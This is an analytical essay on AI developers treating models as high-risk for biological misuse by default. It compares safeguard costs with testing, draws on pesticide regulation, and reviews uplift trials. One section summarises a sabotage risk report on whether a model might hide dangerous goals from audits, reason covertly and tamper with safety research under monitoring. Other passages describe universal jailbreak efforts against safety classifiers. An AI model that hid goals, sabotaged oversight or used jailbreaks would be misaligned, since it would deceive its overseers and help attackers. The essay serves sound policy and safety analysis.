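The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the first generation's rate, testers would have been expected to find three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The bounty's rules and questions also changed between versions. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the last system in more than 1,700 hours. However, none of the bounty's participants fully broke the two-stage system that lacked probes either, and experts outside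 the bounty later did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

The most recent figures come from a public bounty on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model. SC Media reported in June 2026 that the bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts over some 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but two attacks worked on particular, simpler tasks. The tests seem to have been about cyberattacks, so they are only indirect evidence on biology.

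The false-positive rate of one refusal in 2,000 is an average over all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with biology, so it may understate how often the classifiers refuse biologists' harmless queries. If 1% of harmless queries concern biology and all the mistaken refusals fall among them, the classifiers refuse one harmless biology query in 20, which is often enough for a biologist to notice.

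### The same reasoning applied to sabotage

Anthropic has also used this approach for a danger unrelated to weapons. Its old policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model able to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Deciding whether a model could do this work proved hard, so Anthropic committed to writing reports to the AI R&D-4 standard for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities".

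Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might use its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's work, for instance by skewing the results of safety research. It puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

The report has four main claims:

- models trained by Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursue consistently;
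- Anthropic looked for such goals in Opus 4.6 and found none;
- the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding them from that search;
- its ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans is too limited for it to do ambitious harm while the company is monitoring it.

The last two are claims about capability. The first also depends partly on capability, because it relies on Anthropic's experience with Opus 4.5 and would fail if that model were much less capable. So Anthropic replaced one vague question about capability with several narrower ones. Those may be more useful to answer, since each bears on whether a particular safeguard will hold, but they still need tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case on misaligned models by claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists among its limitations that those capabilities may be stronger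 than the company believes.

### Whether the effort really moves

Default designation frees effort for safeguards only if evaluations and safeguards compete for the same money or people. No developer seems to have published how it divides its money or staff between the two, so the evidence is indirect.

Testing and safeguards mostly require different skills. Machine-learning researchers build classifiers and security engineers limit outgoing data, while a wet-lab trial needs biologists. Cancelling the trial frees money to hire a security engineer, but it doesn't free anyone with those skills. The overlap is greatest among experts on biological weapons. Deloitte graded Anthropic's written uplift trials, and both Deloitte and SecureBio advised the company on the threats its safeguards should address. Testing and safeguards also both take up managers' attention. Karnofsky warns that safety-minded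 staff often do much of the work that these policies create, and risk being drawn away from what should be their top priorities.

Anthropic published a second generation of classifiers in the same nine months as it ran its randomised trial, so it seems to have faced little trade-off between safeguards and testing. A company with less money might have had to choose between them.

Even when effort does move to safeguards, it may not go where it is most useful. Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether resistance to jailbreaks on these few topics deserved all the energy it got. He thinks the researchers behind the classifiers might have done something better with their time, although the project was fairly quick and produced something useful. He also asks whether moderate resistance on a wider range of topics would have been better. In security, he worries that the emphasis on protecting weights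 led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have helped against all sorts of attacks. Stein-Perlman considers misuse through a developer's own service a relatively small problem, partly because an attacker can use a model with weaker safeguards or one whose weights anyone can download.

A reader who replied to Karnofsky's post went further, guessing that about ten hours of effort is enough to jailbreak any model and barely inconveniences anyone serious about building a weapon. The reader admitted thinking about the subject for perhaps five hours, and the figure is probably too low for Anthropic's classifiers. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, universal jailbreaks of the first-generation system took 27 hours on average, and the only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Whether 100 hours is a serious obstacle depends on how long the whole project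 takes and how much the model speeds it up.

### How much protection is enough

The main difficulty for this view is that the safeguards a model needs depend on how much it would help an attacker without them. A weak safeguard is enough if that help would be slight, but even a strong one may not be enough if the help would greatly improve the attacker's chances. A developer that doesn't know how much help its model gives therefore can't tell whether its safeguards are adequate.

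Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show exactly where this knowledge is needed. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Theirs concerns a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such attempts people make each year (a), how much damage a success would do (D), and how long attackers persist before giving up, which is a distribution f(t). If p(t) is the chance of success after working for a time t, then:

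expected damage per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates the damage once for a world without its model and once for a world with the model and its safeguards. The difference is the damage the model adds, which must be below the limit.

To find p(t) for the guarded model, the developer starts from the unguarded one. An attacker who makes Q requests per week needs r/Q weeks to make r requests. With safeguards in the way, the same r requests take an extra time E(r), which the developer measures by paying a red team, people who try to evade the safeguards. The attacker makes the same progress, only later:

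p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Red-teaming supplies only E(r), while p_unguarded and Q come from dangerous-capability evaluations. In effect, p_unguarded is the result of an uplift trial. Clymer and colleagues assume that such evaluations have already confirmed that the unguarded model gives meaningful help, but a developer that designates a model high-risk by default doesn't know whether it does.

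An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, and each attacker gives up after 30 weeks. A success kills 1,000 people, and 1% of attempts succeed without the model. The developer's limit is 50 added deaths a year. Its safeguards force an attacker to spend an hour on evasion for every hour of useful work with the model, so 30 weeks with the guarded model achieve as much as 15 with the unguarded one. The developer doesn't know whether each week with the unguarded model adds 0.08 or 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success.

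| | Weak help (0.08 points a week) | Strong help (0.4 points a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Success after 30 weeks, unguarded | 2.4% | 12% |
| Success after 30 weeks, guarded | 1.2% | 6% |
| Added deaths per year, guarded | 20 | 500 |
| Evasion needed per hour of work to meet the limit | 0.6 hours | 7 hours |

The same safeguards are more than sufficient in one case and miss the limit by a factor of ten in the other, and red-teaming, however extensive, would not show which case is real.

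The calculation also shows why the time it takes to find a jailbreak can mislead. Most of the effort in a universal jailbreak goes into finding it once. If that takes 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, and the jailbreak then keeps working, the attacker has 27.5 weeks left, and with strong help the chance of success falls only from 12% to 11%. Protection then depends on stopping the jailbreak from working for long, or on making the model less useful while it does. Cunningham and colleagues found that Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one jailbreaking method and to 32% under another. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary developer bans suspicious accounts and retrains its classifiers every 24 hours.

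How quickly a developer must respond depends on the model. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone, and the risk takes three months to pass the limit, so a developer that can respond within one month is fast enough. A one-month response would be far too slow if the model could enable a user to cause large-scale harm in a few days.

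### Building for the worst plausible case

A developer can reply that it doesn't need to know which column of the table it is in, because it can assume the model gives strong help, build safeguards that make an attacker spend seven hours for every useful hour, and meet the limit either way. Clymer and colleagues allow for something similar when evading the safeguards takes so long that an attacker would plainly lose more time than the model saves. Experts can then judge the safeguards sufficient without a detailed estimate of uplift.

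The developer still has to decide what the worst plausible case is. If it had allowed for a model that adds 2 points a week, seven hours of evasion would no longer have been enough. The developer needs some evidence about capability to set an upper bound. A rough test may be enough for that, even when only an expensive one could show how far below the bound the model lies. Clymer and colleagues also warn that very conservative assumptions risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

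Claude Fable 5 shows how large the burden can be. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, rather than hold the whole model back for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifiers. Anthropic describes the setting as a safety margin, in which the classifiers block probably harmless requests to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In August it narrowed the margin, which cut diverted biology queries by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use the model for much of their work. In November, Anthropic still warned on its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page that many biology queries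 would go to a less capable model, and invited life scientists to apply for adjusted safeguards.

In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said such interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Anthropic's assessments had, however, already indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. The company blocked so much because its classifiers couldn't yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and another test of the model's overall danger wouldn't have changed that. The improvement in August came from several weeks' work in which Anthropic rewrote the classifiers' constitution to spell out harmless uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifiers. That supports putting effort into safeguards, at least once a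 developer has good reason to think its model is dangerous.

When a developer doesn't know how much help its model gives, whether a trial is worth running depends on the burden of over-protection. In the example, a developer that builds safeguards for strong help when the model gives only weak help makes them more than eleven times as hard to evade as they need to be. If it can do this with classifiers that add 1% to its computing costs and refuse one harmless query in 2,000, avoiding the excess is hardly worth a long trial. If it has to block nearly all biology queries, the excess could be a greater burden than the trial.

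## The view that a costly default gives developers a reason to test

If over-protecting a model burdens a developer more than testing it would, that burden can give the developer a reason to test. Anyone who wants developers to test should therefore want the default to be burdensome, provided that good evidence can lift it. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such rules "penalty defaults" in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989). If a court fills a gap in a contract with terms that the better-informed side dislikes, that side has a reason to reveal what it knows before signing. With an AI model, the developer is the better-informed side, and it escapes the default by showing that the model is below the threshold.

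By the earlier formula for the value of a test, a costly default gives developers a reason to test if the safeguards cost a lot, most of that cost stops once the developer clears the model, and the developer has a fair chance of clearing it. AI developers have worked under default designations only since 2025, but makers of chemicals and pesticides have worked under something similar for decades.

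### Safety factors that data can remove

Toxicologists usually have to work out a safe dose for people from experiments on animals. They find the highest dose that does the animals no harm and divide it by "uncertainty factors". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by default divides by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. It can add further factors if, for example, the studies were too short or an important one is missing:

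acceptable daily dose = highest harmless dose in animals ÷ (10 × 10 × any further factors)

The factors compensate for missing knowledge, so supplying that knowledge can reduce them. Researchers had measured how quickly pregnant rats and pregnant women clear boron through their kidneys, and in 2004 the EPA used those measurements to replace part of each default factor. The combined factor fell from 100 to 66, which raised the acceptable dose by about half.

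Congress created a stricter default for children in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996. When the EPA sets limits for pesticide residues in food, it must apply an extra tenfold safety margin to allow for harm before and after birth and for gaps in the data on children. It may use a different margin only if "reliable data" show that the different margin will be safe for infants and children.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that animals tolerate 10 milligrams of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight per day. The two ordinary factors lower the acceptable dose to 0.1 milligrams, and the children's factor lowers it to 0.01. If children already take in 0.03 milligrams from all the crops sprayed with it, the manufacturer must either give up the pesticide's use on some of those crops or produce data that justify removing the children's factor. The Act also required the EPA to review about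 9,700 existing residue limits within ten years, so the default threatened products that were already earning money.

The European Union went further in its 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, which has an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year has to register it and supply data on its properties, with more data required for larger tonnages. If the company doesn't register the substance, it can't sell it.

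### Whether firms produced the data

Pesticide makers did produce data. In *The Use of Developmental Neurotoxicity Data in Pesticide Risk Assessments* (2010), Raffaele and colleagues looked at a kind of study that became much more common after the 1996 Act, in which researchers expose rats before and after birth and check how their brains and behaviour develop. By the end of 2008 the EPA had reviewed such studies for 72 pesticides. Of the 67 without major flaws, 15 had supplied the starting dose for at least one of the EPA's risk calculations, so the studies affected the limits. The default wasn't the only reason companies did them, however, because the EPA can order a manufacturer to do a study and suspend the product if it refuses, and it ordered many of these.

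Some companies also produced more troubling data by giving pesticides to paid volunteers. They hoped to remove the old factor for differences between animals and people, which would offset the new factor for children. The groups were often small, and a small study can easily make a harmful dose look safe. If a dose harms one person in ten, six volunteers will all escape harm 53% of the time. The companies had a strong motive to remove the factor, which isn't quite the same as a motive to find out whether people needed it. After a long controversy, the EPA restricted such studies in 2006.

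REACH had a similar effect on a larger scale. By the last deadline for existing substances, in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000. Many filled gaps by inferring a substance's properties from those of similar substances instead of running new tests. When the European Chemicals Agency checked 286 registrations that year, it found important safety information missing from about three-quarters. This share overstates the problem because the agency tends to pick registrations it already suspects, but requiring data before companies can sell a substance evidently produces a good deal of poor data too.

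In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), Wagner argues that without such a rule, firms avoid producing incriminating information. People who sue a manufacturer in the United States generally have to prove that its product can cause the harm they suffered, and they usually can't if nobody has studied the product. A manufacturer that pays for a study may therefore be paying for evidence against itself.

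Ordinary industrial chemicals in the United States fit this description. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, companies could go on selling existing chemicals without testing them, and the EPA had to make a formal finding about a chemical's risks or people's exposure to it before it could order tests. In 1998 the EPA reviewed the roughly 3,000 chemicals made or imported in the largest volumes and found no public data on basic toxicity for 43% of them and a full basic set for only 7%. Pesticides are an imperfect comparison, because they are meant to kill things and regulators have always watched them more closely. Still, the difference is what one would expect if firms test when missing data would prevent sales, but not when it helps them avoid regulation.

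### What the default costs an AI developer

The most burdensome safeguards so far diverted most biology and chemistry requests when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, partly because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research and partly because models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models of Fable's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task.

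Biologists soon complained. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes trying to use Fable to rewrite salmon in another programming language. Salmon is a widely used program that estimates gene activity from sequencing data. Patro had already converted several of the laboratory's other programs, mostly with Opus models. Fable's safeguards flagged the request at once and gave Patro the option of passing it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, on cremieux.xyz, an anonymous biologist wrote that safeguards as strict as those at Fable's launch would block undergraduate coursework and people's questions about their own health.

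Anthropic has since fixed much of this, but not for the people with the most to gain from the model. The August changes to the classifiers mainly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. In September, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, queries about life-science research and development still went to Opus models. Results in the same announcement suggest what those researchers were missing. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users, designed small proteins meant to bind to 12 targets in the body, often a first step towards a drug. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%.

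The diversion burdens biologists, but it gives Anthropic a financial reason to test only if Anthropic loses money too. A biologist whose question goes to Opus is still a customer using an Anthropic model. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions triggered any of the safeguards, including those on cyberattacks. The diversion may also affect some users' work less than they fear. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, that model scored 85.1% on a protein-design benchmark, compared with 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. On a wider benchmark of scientific research, the safeguards on Fable 5.2 lowered its score only from 75.3% to 74.6%. Neither comparison is a good guide to the effect on virologists, whose questions the safeguards on Opus may also block.

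A more serious difficulty for this view is that Fable 5 is unlikely to be cleared by testing. Anthropic already believes the model could give a malicious user significant help, and an expensive trial would probably only confirm that. Anthropic has less evidence that its smaller models are dangerous, but their safeguards are also narrower and cheaper. The burden therefore tends to be heaviest for the models least likely to be cleared.

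Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards for a very capable model cost $200 million and the model has a 5% chance of being below the threshold. On the assumptions most favourable to testing in the earlier example, a test is worth $2.5 million. For a smaller model with a 50% chance and safeguards that cost $10 million, a test is worth $1.25 million. The developer would not buy a $3 million test for either model. If safeguards for the smaller model cost $200 million instead, the test would be worth $25 million. Many pesticides are probably closer to this last case, since a manufacturer could lose a large market over a chemical that may well be safe enough.

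Anthropic responded to the burden of Fable's safeguards by retraining the classifiers to recognise harmless questions and setting up a way for professionals to bypass them, rather than by looking for evidence that the model was harmless. It also tested Mythos 5.1 extensively for chemical and biological risks. In some tests, experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. In another, biologists with doctorates worked with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic concluded from the results that the model fell short of the next higher threshold, and kept the same safeguards.

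AI offers one good example of a costly default leading to a test. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without classifiers, so a model that needs them can't be released this way. In August 2025, weeks after it first designated a model as High, OpenAI wanted to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Its researchers first trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and in cyberattacks. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this version did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, and the company published the weights. The release depended on this result, which OpenAI got by comparing two models, without a wet-lab trial. But the comparison could only be as sound as the earlier judgement on o3, which OpenAI had described as on the cusp of High.

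### Whether any model has left

Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards was reversible from the start, and the company said it would keep evaluating the model. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said Anthropic could return to the lighter protections of its earlier models if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter ones.

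No developer appears to have used such an exit. Anthropic has announced no finding that Opus 4 was below the threshold, and OpenAI has announced none for ChatGPT agent or GPT-5. There was little time to establish this for Opus 4 before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 4.1, under the same protections in August 2025, less than three months after the original. A finding that Opus 4 was harmless would have lost much of its value by then, because it wouldn't have applied to a more capable successor. A pesticide, by contrast, can stay on the market unchanged for decades, so a two-year study can pay for itself over the next twenty years.

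Developers have instead cleared models at the time of release. Besides Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic cleared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model it released in October 2025 under its older, lighter protections after tests indicated only limited risk. These decisions show that a weak enough model can stay out of the high-risk category, but not that evidence can get a model out once it is in.

The more capable of the smaller models are now treated as high-risk too. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, the company had "conservatively treated" the previous model, Sonnet 4.6, as passing CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. Because Sonnet 5 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic treated it the same way, with classifiers, a bug bounty and protection against theft of its weights.

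The same document is the clearest evidence that designation reduces testing. Because Sonnet 5 wasn't Anthropic's most capable model, the company ran only automated tests for biological risk and left out expert red-teaming, uplift trials and anything else that needed human participants. Three of the tests concerned CB-1, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic had declared saturated 13 months earlier. Anthropic also explains that when a model passes a threshold and the necessary protections are in place, it may analyse the threshold question in less detail, because the answer is "less load-bearing" for the overall risk.

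A defender of this view could reply that they would predict this, because the protections on Sonnet 5 impose little burden and nobody is desperate to remove them. That is fair, so Sonnet 5 is evidence against relying on the default to produce tests, but not against the theory itself. Making the protections on such models more burdensome just to create a motive for testing would be a strange policy, though, because it would punish users for the sake of a test that might not be good enough to clear the model anyway.

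AI developers also gain less from partial evidence than pesticide companies do. In pesticide law, each uncertainty factor covers a particular gap in the evidence, so a company that fills one gap gets some relief even if others remain, as happened with boron. A capability threshold has no such intermediate steps. If a trial halves the uncertainty about a model but leaves it possibly above the threshold, the developer gains nothing unless it chooses to narrow what the classifiers block. Anthropic left itself room to "adjust" as well as remove the protections on Opus 4, and an adjustment tied to a particular finding would come closer to the boron case. For example, a developer could agree in advance to stop blocking questions about one laboratory technique if a trial showed that the model didn't help novices with it.

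People outside the company, who bear much of the burden, can do little to produce the evidence themselves. The anonymous biologist complained that outsiders can't see the questions in Anthropic's biosecurity tests, how it runs them or how it grades the answers, so they can't judge whether the tests justify the blocking. The biologist instead looked at a biology benchmark that Anthropic does share and reported several mistakes, such as a question about a human organ whose data came from mouse genes. The biologist hadn't checked every question thoroughly, and errors in one benchmark don't prove that there are errors in another. There are good reasons to keep questions about weapons secret, but the secrecy means outsiders don't know what evidence is needed, whereas a pesticide maker knows which study the EPA wants.

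The safeguards can hinder outside testing. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a report from deeplearning.ai, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Others withheld their private questions because Anthropic insisted on keeping all prompts for 30 days. Anthropic can test versions of its models without the safeguards, so the problem mainly affects outsiders who might have done the testing for it.

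### Vetted access

A developer can loosen its safeguards for the people they hurt most by vetting those people, without learning anything about the model. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The program offers selected institutions a less restricted service. Before granting access, OpenAI reviews how the institution is run, its biosafety and security controls, and what it intends to do with the models.

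Anthropic promised something similar when it launched Fable 5, starting with a small number of researchers. By September it had developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first participants. The programme gives vetted professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development. Access to Mythos was then limited to a set of US organisations. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2 through the programme.

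This is a sensible way to help biologists. A vaccine researcher may need the same knowledge that a weapon-maker would want. No test of the model's overall ability can distinguish the two people, but a check on who they are and where they work might. Even if a perfect trial proved a model dangerous, there would be good reason to let the vaccine researcher use it.

It also removes much of the incentive to run the trial. In the earlier example, the safeguards cost the developer $50 million. Suppose that $20 million of this is lost business from life scientists, and that a $2 million vetting programme wins back $16 million of it. The safeguards now cost $36 million. Even if clearing the model would save that whole amount for the rest of the model's life, the value of the test falls from $3.75 million to $2.7 million. This is less than the test's $3 million cost, so the developer no longer buys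 it. More precise classifiers have the same effect, because letting more harmless questions through makes the default cheaper to keep.

The effect may be larger than the money alone would produce, because of who gets access. Drug companies and large research institutions have the most to lose from the blocking, and they have the scientists, laboratories and influence to demand better evidence or help produce it. They are also the most likely to pass the checks. Once they have, the users still blocked are students, independent scientists, small foreign laboratories and people like Patro, who write software for biologists. Those users can complain, but few of them could pay for a wet-lab trial or persuade a developer to run one.

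Vetted access could also help testing. Scientists who can use a model without the usual biology safeguards can better study what it adds to laboratory work, and a developer could learn from its programme more easily by asking some participants to do part of their work without the model. This would measure how much the model helps trained professionals, which is closer to the question behind CB-2, about novel weapons, than to the one behind CB-1, about novices.

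Pesticide law also has a form of vetted access. The EPA allows only certified applicators, or people working under them, to use some of the more dangerous products, but manufacturers must still supply toxicity studies. AI developers offer vetted access by choice, and unless a regulator makes testing a condition, they can keep expanding it without running any uplift trials.

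## Whether a better test could separate the models

A developer's weak motive to test does little harm unless an affordable test could tell dangerous models from harmless ones in time to matter, in which case the weak motive holds back a valuable tool. The argument over default designation therefore depends partly on what testing can achieve, and the best evidence on that comes from uplift trials.

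Three trials run in 2025 compared people who could use only the internet with people who could also use AI models, on increasingly realistic work. Before designating Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices worked in a laboratory.

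| Trial | People | Time | Measure | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | groups of 8–10 | up to 2 days | average score of plans | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% (Opus 4), 42% ± 11% (Sonnet 4) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | accuracy across all tests | about 5% | over 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | 8 weeks | completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

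### Trials at a desk

Anthropic's planning trial put its models in a plausible order. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. The ratio was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 1.53 for the older Sonnet 3.7. Based on its threat analysis, Anthropic regarded a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but so close to it that Anthropic didn't rule out the risk.

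With groups this small, Opus 4 could have landed on either side of the limit by chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.6. Anthropic would have needed more than ten times as many people to show that a ratio of 2.53 was really below 2.8.

The upper limit had a different problem, which Epoch AI pointed out in its review of developers' tests. It was five times the internet group's score of 25%, or 125%, so no model could have reached it if scores stopped at 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of at least 0.8, would have required a score of 105% on the same scale. The trial could therefore clear a model or leave it in doubt, but it may have been unable to show that a model posed the risk being tested for.

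The computer-based trial, by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found a larger and clearer effect. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI models and not using them. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one long coding task each. Overall, the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without the models and 28% with them, above the specialists' average of 22%.

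However, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people's skill at using a model limited what the trial could measure. The models also showed no benefit on one long virology task, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper on which the task was based. An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. Still, a similar pair of tasks was among the few tests that Anthropic thought could help rule a model in. A model might score highly on such a task but add little for someone who already has the right paper.

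Zhang and colleagues concluded that governments and developers should either show that models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier, or strengthen the safeguards before making the models widely available. That is close to the principle of default designation. But their own trial couldn't settle the matter, because its participants did no laboratory work.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

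A nonprofit called Active Site ran the laboratory trial, which remains the largest public experiment of its kind. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The organisers gave them goals, a safety course and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols or help with the science.

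The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. People in the AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with the models cutting people's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

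The partial results look better for the models. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after seeing the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this a positive trend that isn't statistically significant.

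The trial's main weakness was that very few participants completed the core tasks. The team had chosen its sample size expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Others had made the same mistake. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

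Records of the participants' activity help explain the result. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better at showing how to handle cells. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

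The trial by Hong and colleagues is almost certainly the one Anthropic says it supported. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, together with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues list the Forum and Sentinel Bio among their funders and thank four Anthropic employees for help. Six days after they published, Anthropic wrote that an extensive wet-lab trial, which it did not name, had given ambiguous results.

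Anthropic also ran its own small laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. It found no sign that Claude helped, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of a barrier than many people thought. Active Site's results support that for growing cells, but not for the harder tasks.

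UK government findings suggest that AI gives more help. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that in late 2024 models first wrote laboratory protocols that looked accurate, and that wet-lab work has since shown such protocols to be feasible. The best models were up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* adds that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus with a model as with the internet alone. The Institute also found that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

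These findings are compatible with Active Site's. Writing a protocol is mostly desk work, and the computer-based trial also found a large effect on desk work. Novices can succeed with a model, but that doesn't show how many would have succeeded without one, and more than half of Active Site's internet group grew cells. The Institute said it aimed to publish more of its laboratory results.

### The zone of ambiguity

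These trials leave a developer in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests can't show whether the risk is low or high and laboratory trials end too late. Anthropic (2026) added that this ambiguity had weakened its case for action by governments and other companies, because it couldn't say definitively that any model had crossed a threshold.

Nearly eight months passed between the first session of Active Site's trial and publication, and Anthropic had by then released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. If a model's commercial life ends when its successor arrives, the developer gains nothing by using a trial this slow to clear the model, however cheap or accurate the trial is.

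Yet the trial may have come closer to clearing the models of mid-2025 than Anthropic's word "ambiguous" suggests. Anthropic had taken its limit of 2.8 from an analysis of real attacks and applied it to written plans as a precaution. A laboratory trial is closer to a real attack than a written plan is, and the top of the range in Active Site's trial, 2.62, is below the limit. This could have supported a case for lifting Opus 4's designation.

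The case would have been weak, since it rests on nine successes in total. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, perhaps with a model's help. An attacker might also spend longer than eight weeks learning to use a model well. But a larger trial with the same result would have been hard to dismiss.

### What an old null result says about a new model

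If a trial shows that one model gives dangerous help, a more capable successor very probably does too. A reassuring result is weaker evidence about successors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial leaves only a 10% chance that a model is above the threshold, and that each new generation has a 15% chance of crossing it if the last one hadn't. Three generations later, the chance that the current model is above the threshold is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85³, or about 45%. If the trial had instead left a 90% chance for the first model, the chance three generations later would be about 94%.

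Active Site's measurement of how often novices succeed with only the internet will stay useful longer than its result for any model, because that rate should change slowly. Experts had disagreed about the rate for years. If researchers now find that 20% of novices succeed with a new model, they can compare that with a measured 6.6% instead of a guess.

The trial also showed that a model can beat specialists on written virology questions and still not help many novices complete the laboratory work. High scores on those questions are therefore less alarming than they looked in early 2025, including for later models with similar scores. The trial is weaker evidence about a model that has overcome the particular weaknesses that held people back. Hong and colleagues mention that newer biology systems already make far fewer errors in analysing sequences, and they warn against treating their result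 as an estimate of the worst case.

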